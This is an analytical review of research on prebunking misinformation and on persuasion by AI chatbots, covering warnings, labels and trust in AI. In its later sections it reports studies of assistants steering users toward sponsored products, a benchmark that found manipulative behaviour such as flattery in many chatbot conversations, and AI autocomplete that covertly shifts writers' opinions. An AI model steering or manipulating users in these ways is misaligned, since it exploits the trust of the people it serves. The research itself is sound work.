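Reports on prebunking often don't distinguish between recognizing a manipulation technique, believing fewer false claims, and behaving differently. On average, the videos' effect on recognition was more than twice their effect on trust and about three times their effect on willingness to share. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later, all three effects were larger, but the effect on recognition was still the largest (0.67, compared with 0.44 for trust and 0.34 for willingness to share).

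Even the last two columns only approximate belief and behaviour, since the manipulative posts weren't necessarily false and nobody actually shared anything.

Vocabulary also partly explains the large effect on recognition. Participants watch a video defining a false dichotomy, and minutes later they judge whether a post contains one. Some people in the control group may never have heard the term, even if they could see something was wrong with the post.

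### One question on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube advertisements in the United States. About 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30 per cent of these viewers received an optional quiz question with a headline, such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem", and four possible answers. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen either video.

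The viewers recognized the technique about 5 per cent more often, typically about 18 hours after watching. The effect was larger for the video about false dichotomies than for the one about emotional language. It also varied by headline, from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. In later work, members of the same team describe the result as 5 to 10 per cent, but the average was 5. That average fell just short of the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

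Google told the University of Cambridge that YouTube advertising typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1 per cent. The videos did well by that standard, but the comparison is of limited use because remembering a brand and recognizing a logical fallacy are very different tasks. Each view cost only about five cents.

The quiz had two more serious weaknesses. Viewers entered the treatment group by watching at least 30 seconds of an advertisement they could have skipped, but the control group had no such requirement. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect the kind of person who watches an educational advertisement. All six headlines were also manipulative, so someone who had learned to see emotional language everywhere would have scored well.

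### The European election videos

Later campaigns were much larger. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google, its Jigsaw unit and Moonshot, an organization that works against online harms, made three videos for viewers aged 45 and over about scapegoating, discrediting opponents and missing context. The videos ran as advertisements and reached over 120 million people in five countries, according to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*.

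In four of those countries, 304,565 people answered a one-question YouTube survey, which viewers received within 48 hours of seeing a video. Viewers detected the technique 1.53 per cent more often than the control groups. One of the three videos had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland. Moonshot estimates that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognizing manipulation, but this assumes the advertisements helped everyone they reached as much as they helped survey respondents.

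Results from the same organizers' other campaigns vary widely. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports average gains of 8.7 per cent in Ukraine in 2024, 5.4 per cent in Germany in 2023 and 1.8 per cent in Indonesia in 2023. The best result, 17.8 per cent, came from a Ukrainian video about astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). Moonshot suggests the video gave people a useful name for something they already saw often. This is plausible, but it also suggests the quiz partly measured whether viewers had learned a new word.

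*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested the European videos more thoroughly, three months after the vote, but in a survey rather than a real feed. The 19,735 participants, all aged 45 or over, watched either one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, and rated posts immediately afterwards. The researchers had also removed 7,792 people who failed attention checks, whereas advertising campaigns can't filter out inattentive viewers.

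On one measure, the 50-second videos had a small effect in the intended direction. They widened the gap between people's manipulativeness ratings for manipulative and neutral posts by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. Ratings of the neutral posts hardly changed, so general suspicion doesn't seem to explain the gain.

The results were worse when people had to name the technique or answer "none of the above". The 50-second videos made people better at naming the technique in manipulative posts, by 0.21 to 0.36, but worsened their answers about neutral posts by 0.13 to 0.20. With the 20-second versions, the harm nearly matched the benefit. For example, the short video about missing context improved answers about manipulative posts by 0.28 and worsened answers about neutral ones by 0.24.

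The paper's combined score for naming techniques makes the videos look more effective than this. The researchers took the share of manipulative posts that people labelled correctly and subtracted the share of neutral posts that they correctly identified as neutral. Wrongly calling a neutral post manipulative therefore raises the score instead of lowering it, and the reported gains of 0.14 to 0.38 come partly from these mistakes. The researchers discuss the extra mistakes and suggest that unfamiliar wrong answers in the multiple-choice question may have confused people.

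Unexpectedly, the improvement in sharing intentions also came mainly from neutral posts, which all the videos made people more willing to share. Only one video made them less willing to share manipulative posts, by just 0.04, and the 50-second scapegoating video made them slightly more willing. The researchers think the videos may have encouraged sharing in general.

### Who answered the Instagram quiz?

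In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) placed a 19-second advertisement in the Instagram feeds of 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The advertisement warned of emotional manipulation and gave a weakened example of it, the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

Between one and ten days later, people in both groups answered a quiz question about whether another headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the treatment group, 59.55 per cent correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.21 per cent of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later the figures were 66.39 and 43.98 per cent, so the gap had not shrunk.

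The researchers assigned people to groups by birth month. Users born in April, July or October formed the control group, and the others could see the advertisement. This is a sensible substitute for random assignment, since birth month is unlikely to affect how well people spot manipulation. But within the treatment group, the researchers sent the quiz only to users who had watched at least half of the video. That left 45,285 people, about 12 per cent of those the advertisement had reached, and 403 of them answered. The control group also supplied 403 answers, but from a much larger pool with no such filter.

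The experiment therefore compares people who had watched half an advertisement about manipulation with people who might have swiped past it. The quiz response rate was also higher in the treatment group, at 0.85 per cent compared with 0.34 per cent in the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated users may have watched the video. They argue that the bias from choosing to answer the quiz was the same in both groups, but this is hard to accept when the response rates differed so much.

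The control group's score is another reason for caution, because it was only 38 per cent when guessing between two answers should give about 50. The researchers had put the correct answer on the left so that people would choose it deliberately. If careless taps tend to land on the right, an attentive group will beat a careless one even if it has learned nothing. The treatment group scored about ten points above what guessing would give.

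The five-month result isn't strong evidence of lasting protection either. The second quiz probably reached different people from the same pools, and far fewer answered in the treatment group (244) than in the control group (432). Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the gap didn't fade because a message about one technique is easy to remember. But we would also expect a lasting gap if the groups had differed from the start. That explanation is at least as likely, since the effect of other short videos has faded within days or weeks.

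A better comparison would show the control group an unrelated video and send the quiz only to people who watched half of it. Comparing everyone in the two sets of birth months would also be fair, but the effect would be much harder to detect because most of the treatment group had barely seen the advertisement.

### What people actually shared

The YouTube and Instagram quizzes measured only recognition, not whether viewers had come to believe fewer false claims. The Instagram study also recorded one action, clicking a link to learn more about prebunking. In the treatment group, 0.31 per cent of quiz views led to a click, compared with 0.11 per cent in the control group. But people who watch half an advertisement are probably also more likely to click on a link, so this result has the same weakness as the quiz.

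The two preregistered studies in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* measured what people posted and retweeted on Twitter, now X. The researchers chose 967,640 accounts from the followers of people who had posted misinformation. They used a 30-second version of the emotional-language video as the inoculation and a video about children's learning as the control. They expected users who saw the inoculation to share fewer angry or fearful posts and fewer links to unreliable sources.

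They found no meaningful change. In the first study, each group posted more than eight million tweets with links, and about 0.47 per cent of those tweets pointed to unreliable sources in both groups. In the second, the few significant differences in emotional language were the opposite of the intended effect, and the researchers attribute them to chance. They also invited users from the first study to take a test like the one in the laboratory experiments. The results showed no improvement either, but they got only 68 usable responses.

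These results don't show that the video fails to change behaviour, because very few people in the treatment group saw it. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30 per cent of the accounts on the researchers' lists and replaced the rest with similar users. Only about a quarter of the targeted users then saw a video, so at most 7.5 per cent of the intended audience watched it, and the researchers couldn't identify those viewers.

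If the video made its viewers share a fifth fewer unreliable links, and 7.5 per cent of a group had seen it, the group's rate would fall only from 0.47 per cent to about 0.463 per cent. A worthwhile effect on viewers could therefore be very hard to see in the group's average.

The researchers also compared posts from different periods before and after the campaign began. The video appeared to reduce the sharing of certain emotions over some periods and increase it over others. When they compared the hour before with the hour after, the effects almost vanished. Another statistical method, applied to similar data, gave small effects in the opposite direction. Someone who chose one period and one method after seeing the data could therefore have reported that the video worked. The researchers recommend deciding in advance how long an effect should last, and they criticize studies that report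 a very short benefit and leave out the later data.

Even a campaign that reached everyone might not change sharing very much, because it can only change the behavior of people who share unreliable content by mistake. Studies that the researchers cite suggest that many people who share misinformation do so out of habit or political loyalty, and a lesson about emotional language gives them little reason to stop. The others have to watch the video, learn from it, and see something they would otherwise have shared before its effect fades.

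Sharing is also only one kind of behaviour. Most people share very little of what they read, so a video could help them ignore bad content without changing what they post. Recognition can also fail to change behaviour in a chat, where a user may notice that the assistant is praising one hotel too warmly and still book it.

A quiz about spotting trolls, by Lees and colleagues, did seem to change behaviour. People retweeted less in the week after taking it than before, while a control group showed no such drop. But retweets of every kind fell, so the quiz may have made people more cautious about sharing anything, including reliable posts.

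## How does trust in AI differ from trust in news media?

Most of the evidence on prebunking comes from studies of headlines, posts and tweets. Whether it applies to chatbots depends partly on how people treat a chatbot's answers. In surveys, people say they trust news from chatbots less than news in general. But when a chatbot gives people advice about their own lives, most report following it.

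### What people say

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries about their news habits for its annual Digital News Report. In 2026, 37 per cent said they trusted most news most of the time, while 20 per cent said they trusted news from AI chatbots (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

The second figure combines two very different groups. Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. These figures average out at 20 only if users make up about a tenth of the sample, so "users" presumably means the 10 per cent who get news from a chatbot every week. These people are unusually interested in news, so they may also trust newspapers more than average. The gap between their 44 per cent and the general public's 37 therefore doesn't show that they prefer chatbots.

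Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also tend to have more people using them for it. This correlation is much stronger than for social media, perhaps because people come across news on social media while doing something else, whereas they deliberately ask a chatbot for it. Experiments on warnings usually assign people to talk to a chatbot whether or not they would have chosen to. Outside the laboratory, the people who see a warning have already chosen to use a chatbot, so fewer of them are sceptics than in these experiments.

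Trust also varies by brand. In six countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 29 per cent of people on average trusted ChatGPT, 18 per cent trusted Google's Gemini, and 12 per cent each trusted Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10 per cent, mainly because few people had heard of them. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the countries, but not in the United Kingdom.

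People may trust AI more on topics other than news. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that British users trust AI for advice on a range of topics and increasingly turn to it for personal support. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a poll for the price comparison company Uswitch, found that 48 per cent of those who use AI for personal advice trust it at least as much as a friend or relative. In the wider sample, 18 per cent had made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice, rising to 40 per cent of Generation Z. The poll is marketing material, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

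A person can distrust a chatbot's account of a war and trust its comments on a job application without contradiction, so we can't use a survey about news to predict how wary someone will be when they ask a chatbot about hotels.

### What people do

Stated trust also differs from reliance, which means acting on an answer. The most direct evidence on reliance comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population and had each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

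Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the chatbot had safety-oriented instructions, whether it was told to give practical advice, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

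In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had. The rate was 77.7 per cent when the chatbot had the participant's details and 73.6 per cent when it did not. Nothing else the researchers varied made a reliable difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a higher figure from the same trial, up to 79 per cent of 6,474 participants. These numbers apparently come from a later version of the paper, since neither appears in the November 2025 version.

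The researchers had told all the participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, but three-quarters followed it anyway. Because everyone received this notice, the trial can't show whether it had any effect.

People also followed advice about serious matters. The rate stayed above 60 per cent for advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, and 62 per cent of people with the most severe problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. This is less worrying because the advice was mostly sensible. A filter replaced possibly harmful messages before anyone saw them, and a later review found that only 0.09 per cent of all messages potentially contained harmful advice. We therefore can't tell from the trial how many people would have followed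 slanted advice.

In the control group, 59.5 per cent said they had followed advice from a chat about their hobbies, so some of the reliance reported in the 75.6 per cent figure may come from suggestions that were easy to follow, or from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody in the trial got advice from a friend, a professional or a leaflet, so it can't show that people follow a chatbot more readily than other sources. Some participants might also have gone to bed earlier or updated their CV without any advice.

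Even with those reservations, the result is striking because more people in the country distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it that year. The survey and the trial involved different people, but both findings can easily be true of the same person. Someone who distrusts a source can still take its advice if they can see for themselves that the advice makes sense. This is reasonable, but it also means they could accept a slanted answer that sounds sensible.

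Some people were more likely than others to follow the chatbot's advice, including younger people, religious believers and those with more experience of chatbots. The trial gives no sign that people become less reliant on chatbots as they use them more, although experienced users may ask better questions and get better advice.

### One assistant for everything

A news story normally carries its publisher's name. Readers may know something about the publisher's record and politics, and they can check how a rival covered the same event. Much advice about misinformation, including lateral reading, assumes they will do this.

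A chatbot answers questions about recipes, medicine and elections under the same name, and most of what a user knows about its reliability comes from unrelated questions. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that users fill the gap in their knowledge with their own theories about what the system knows and whose interests it serves. One person may think it consults all available knowledge, while another may think it promotes a company's views. The same warning could then surprise the first person but be familiar to the second.

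In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 33 per cent of those who get news from chatbots had asked one to assess the reliability of a news source. This use ranked especially high in countries with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania.

Many people who get news from chatbots say they click through to the original publisher. Only 4 per cent of respondents in 27 countries said they always or often do so, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media, but only 9 per cent used chatbots for news. Allowing for rounding, about 40 to 50 per cent of those users therefore said they clicked through regularly. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search or social media to say they did it to verify the story or find out about the source. People may exaggerate such habits in surveys, and a chatbot's answer about which hotel to book may offer no independent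 source to click on.

Relying on a single assistant also changes the harm a warning can do. A reader who loses faith in one newspaper can switch to another, but a user who becomes suspicious of an assistant because of its hotel recommendations may also start to doubt its help with a tax form, even though that help could be good.

### Asking a question, and getting a reply

In McGuire's theory, inoculation works only if people feel threatened, but people who have asked for help have little reason to feel attacked by the answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the most common reasons for getting news from a chatbot were wanting more depth or explanation (42 per cent) and speed (39 per cent). An advance message has to make people suspicious of something they are about to request because they find it useful. This obstacle is plausible, but none of the surveys or trials described here tested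 whether people are less guarded with an answer they have asked for.

Inoculation also prepares people to argue back. An article can't answer a reader's objection, but a chatbot can, and 42 per cent of those who use chatbots for news say they ask follow-up questions. Wardle and colleagues contrast this with the fake news games, in which a fixed decision tree limits what can happen. In a chat, an inoculated user might have a rebuttal ready for the first argument but not for the ones that follow.

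There is good evidence that live AI conversation is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

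The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They also tested an AI limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI did no better than the debaters.

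The AI's advantage over skilled people seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply, rather than from an unusual ability to respond to the individual. The restricted AI could still respond to what people wrote, and its conversations lasted about as many turns. But debaters can reply to objections too, so the experiments don't show how much replying adds compared with a fixed text. Short answers wouldn't solve the problem either, since the restricted AI still moved people by nearly ten points, roughly 70 per cent of what the unrestricted one achieved.

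The number of claims in AI replies makes prebunking difficult. Even a practiced user can't rebut every claim when each reply contains several hundred words of specific claims. In the 12-country climate study, a single short inoculation did very little against 20 tweets, which couldn't respond to a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

The evidence that personalization matters is weaker. In the British advice trial, giving the chatbot a participant's details raised the share of people who reported following its advice by only about four percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues reasonably point out that commercial assistants may remember months of conversations, so their trial could understate the effect.

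### Good help and bad help in the same chat

In a typical prebunking experiment, participants judge a series of separate posts, whereas a chatbot user has one continuous conversation. In the Paris example, the slanted hotel description comes between turns of ordinary help with the trip. Technique-based inoculation teaches people which manipulation techniques to look for, but they still have to keep looking through a lot of material that contains none.

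Poonsiriwong and colleagues make this point and cite two studies of shopping conversations. In one, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that the assistant was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the steering. In the other, people who noticed the steering still often chose the promoted product. Together, the results suggest that steering is hard to recognise in a conversation and that recognising it may not be enough to resist it. Neither study shows that the mixture of helpful and steering passages is the cause, because neither compared it with a conversation that steers throughout.

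As with headlines, how much harm added suspicion does depends on how much of the material is sound, and estimates for chatbots differ widely. DarkBench, a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, found such behaviour in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, while reviewers in the British trial found potential harm in fewer than one message in a thousand. The two figures count different things, since DarkBench includes flattery and claims to have feelings, which the trial's harm filter could let through.

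### Sounding competent

The best-tested prebunking videos teach people to notice emotional language, scapegoating and personal attacks. These signs are useful in a social media post but much less useful against a chatbot that persuades by presenting many facts in calm, well-organized prose.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this strategy worked best. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes part of that research, a study of 19 models with over 76,000 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the study found that prompting and further training could make models more persuasive but sometimes less accurate. A user who has learned to be wary of alarming headlines might find an answer full of information reassuring because it has none of the same warning signs.

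Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that people's trust in chatbots often reflects fluency, an air of authority and human-like presentation rather than accuracy. These cues don't all affect trust in the same way. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people rated a language model on various mental capacities, then made decisions they could revise after getting its advice. Those who considered the model more intelligent were much more likely to accept the advice, while those who thought it could have experiences were, if anything, less likely to. The study measured these beliefs without changing them, so it can't establish that seeing a model as intelligent causes people to follow its advice.

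Human-like traits can even reduce trust in a chatbot. Wardle and colleagues examined transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants treated it as a person with poor judgement, dismissing it as naive or gullible, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows".

This suggests that reminding users they are talking to a machine may address the wrong belief, because people can be aware that a chatbot has no feelings and still think it knows more than they do.

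### When people know that a machine wrote it

If people trusted AI the way they trust a disreputable newspaper, telling them that AI wrote a message should make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, which concerned geoengineering research, importing medicines, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for content. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

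On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). The message was about one point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference was not statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Ignoring the label doesn't explain these results, since 94.6 per cent of the AI-label group believed that AI was the author.

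The experiment is large enough to rule out a big effect for this label, which could have removed at most a little under a fifth of the message's influence. A plain "AI-generated" tag might reduce it slightly more, because this label described the author as an "expert" AI model, which recommends the message as well as disclosing its source. Among those who saw no label, 31 per cent guessed that AI had written the message, which further weakens the contrast. Older people may be an exception to the overall result, as they seemed less persuaded when the message was labelled as AI-written than when it was labelled as human-written.

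Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages remained persuasive because they were logical and full of evidence, so they could convince readers whoever had written them. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm opinions. This should have made it easier to detect a difference between the labels, but the study doesn't show what would happen on a subject like abortion or immigration.

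Other studies have found that people discount messages they believe came from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In a pilot study, Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, people trusted the same cybersecurity advice less when it supposedly came from an AI. But lower ratings of the source don't always lead people to disregard its advice. In another study described in the 2024 review, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but considered its advice just as good and were just as willing to use it.

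### The case that AI is just another source

Some researchers think source credibility will matter for AI much as it does for the news. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, point to decades of research showing that people discount messages from sources they consider politically hostile. They argue that earlier experiments tested AI persuasion before AI had become a partisan subject, and so may have overestimated how persuasive AI will be after it becomes one.

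Views of AI are also beginning to divide along party lines. President Trump has often called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk has blamed left-wing bias on training data, while prominent Democrats have raised concerns about bias against particular groups. Among participants who received no message about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, although most people did not yet have strong opinions about this.

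Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about an AI affect how much it persuades them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its influence on their opinions by 28 per cent. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people with less trust in AI were somewhat less likely to follow its steering, although the researchers measured trust only afterwards. The people who argued with DebunkBot also seem to have resisted partly because of what they thought of it.

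These results are compatible with the failure of the AI label. "AI-generated" identifies a technology without indicating which side it favors, like telling people that a story appeared in a newspaper without naming the newspaper. People with no settled view of AI have little reason to change their minds when they see the label. A claim that a particular assistant opposes their party attributes a motive to it, the kind of information that makes readers discount a hostile newspaper.

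So the difference between AI and news may be partly temporary. If assistants acquire reputations as clear as those of newspapers, an assistant's name could partly replace a warning. But people may choose an assistant whose politics they like, as many do with newspapers, and would then be least suspicious of the one they use most. A political reputation would also do little to help someone choosing a hotel.

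## Does a warning before the conversation weaken AI persuasion?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports AISI's study of 19 language models, which discussed 707 political issues with British adults in conversations averaging nine minutes. The leading commercial models moved people's opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

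Newer models are even more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an AI effect of 13.9 points in the 2026 experiments that set AI systems against champion debaters. Forty-eight per cent of the people who had opposed the AI's position supported it afterwards. AI also increased charitable giving. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. But most of the change in opinion faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

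In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and found chatbots only about as persuasive as a moving video or a real campaign advertisement. Their chatbots typically wrote about 260 to 280 words per conversation, less than the AI systems in the debating experiments wrote in a single reply, so they had little room to present many facts. The chatbots were just as persuasive when they called themselves human as when they called themselves AI. Chen and colleagues also point out that a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, a step that experiments skip.

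Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for real candidates. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged ten points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this doesn't make people immune. It might still have helped them resist, but the study had no uninformed group to compare them with.

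### A short warning about motives

In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand compared people who received a short warning before the conversation with people who received none. The warning explained that language models can be prompted to persuade and can give one-sided answers, that they can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information".

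In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model tried to change their minds about denser building in their neighbourhood, using either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured its effect by averaging five answers, including a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

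In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics, such as import limits or same-sex marriage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in their views by 3.2 points, which just missed statistical significance. The reduction was 3.5 points in another group, which got the warning and was also told that the AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the statement.

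So disclosing the direction of the persuasion added almost nothing. One likely reason is that people could work it out themselves, since the AI nearly always argued against the view they had just given. But each of the two estimates has a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference between the warnings.

On a 100-point scale, trust in generative AI fell 0.8 points more among warned participants than among the others, but the difference was not significant. The data are compatible with a difference of up to 2.4 points, so a large loss of trust from the warning is unlikely.

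Participants in both experiments gave their views immediately after the conversation. Someone who has been warned that an AI may manipulate them might not want to admit that it succeeded, so some of the apparent resistance could be embarrassment. The donation question partly guards against this because it asked people to direct real money, but it was only one answer in five.

### A quarter or a half?

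Orchinik and Rand report, as their headline result, that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent. They also report that warnings reduced it by 2.06 points and that people in the control groups moved by 8.42 points. Dividing 2.06 by 8.42 gives a reduction of 24 per cent, about half the headline figure.

The two percentages come from different calculations. The researchers split their data into 32 comparisons, two from the housing experiment and 30 from the other (two warnings for each of 15 topics). For each comparison, they divided the warning's effect by the change in the matching control group, then averaged the resulting percentages. This can give a quite different result from averaging the effects and the changes first and then dividing.

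Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group in a large experiment moves 4 points and a warning reduces that by 2 points, or 50 per cent. In a small experiment, the control group moves 12 points and the warning reduces that by 3 points, or 25 per cent. If the large experiment gets four times the weight, the average reduction is 45 per cent, or 2.2 points. But dividing 2.2 by the unweighted average movement of the two control groups, which is 8 points, gives only 28 per cent.

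Something similar probably happened here. Meta-analysis weights studies more equally when their results differ widely. The control groups' movement evidently varied widely, since the margin of error around 8.42 runs from 0.5 to 16.3. The percentage reductions did not differ significantly from one another, so the more precise comparisons got more weight.

The 48 per cent figure may also be too high. The second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If a control group that small happens to move a lot, the warning looks more effective by comparison. The percentage also looks more precise, because the researchers are dividing by a larger number. The average therefore gives more weight to comparisons that overstate the warning's effect by chance than to those that understate it.

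The evidence also looks suspiciously stronger when the effect is expressed as a percentage. The pooled effect in points is 3.0 times its standard error, and the strongest planned test reached 3.3, but the pooled percentage is 8.3 times its standard error. A change of units shouldn't make the same data so much more convincing.

On the other hand, 24 per cent may be too low. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, and the AI was usually pushing them in that direction. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore be drift that no warning could prevent. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion. The safest estimate is that it removed about two points, or between a quarter and a half of the AI's effect.

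A British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr in July 2026 supports the general conclusion. They told participants that the chatbot's messages came from a campaign, and gave the chatbot the most effective persuasion prompt from earlier research. Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions in advance made it less persuasive.

### Told that the chatbot favours the other side

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI argued about questions on which reasonable people disagree. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested what happens when a warned user is wrong and the AI is right. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1 had three replies to persuade them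 of the economists' view and was instructed not to deceive them or make up evidence.

Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and are best treated as helpful tools rather than the final word on contested issues
- a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources, which could bias its answers against the participant's own side
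- a "heavy" warning that added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

Both versions contained true facts about Altman. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to President Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The party warnings removed 23 and 28 per cent of the AI's effect. These percentages are ratios of averages, so they are comparable with the 24 per cent from Orchinik and Rand's data rather than with their 48 per cent. The experiments therefore agree more closely than their headlines suggest.

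Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, 34.4 per cent dropped it altogether after the blank screen, compared with 22.1 per cent after the heavy warning.

The notice about bias with no political direction protected people's beliefs less than either party warning, and both differences were significant. Its wording may have weakened it, because it mentions a problem but also that the developers are working on it. Of the four screens, it is the most similar to the standing disclaimers in real chatbots.

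The transcripts suggest that the warned participants resisted by arguing with the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the AI without considering what it said.

This fits McGuire's idea that people can be motivated to defend a belief, and it is better evidence than a questionnaire because it records what people did. As with Braddock's study of extremist propaganda, it doesn't prove that arguing protected people, because doubt about the source could itself have led them to argue more.

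After the heavy warning, people trusted AI chatbots less in general (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). The contrast with Orchinik and Rand's result on trust may be smaller than it looks. If answers on a 100-point trust scale have a standard deviation of about 25, then 0.10 standard deviations is 2.5 points, just outside the range consistent with their data.

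### Suggestions inside the user's own sentences

In the experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a warning did nothing to weaken the AI's persuasion. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays while an AI offered to finish their sentences, so they weren't talking to a chatbot.

The work follows an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant's opinion appeared in those people's posts and then in their answers to a survey.

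*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newer experiments in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. As some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's than those of people who wrote unaided. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone can't account for the effect.

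About 30 per cent of the people who were offered suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too.

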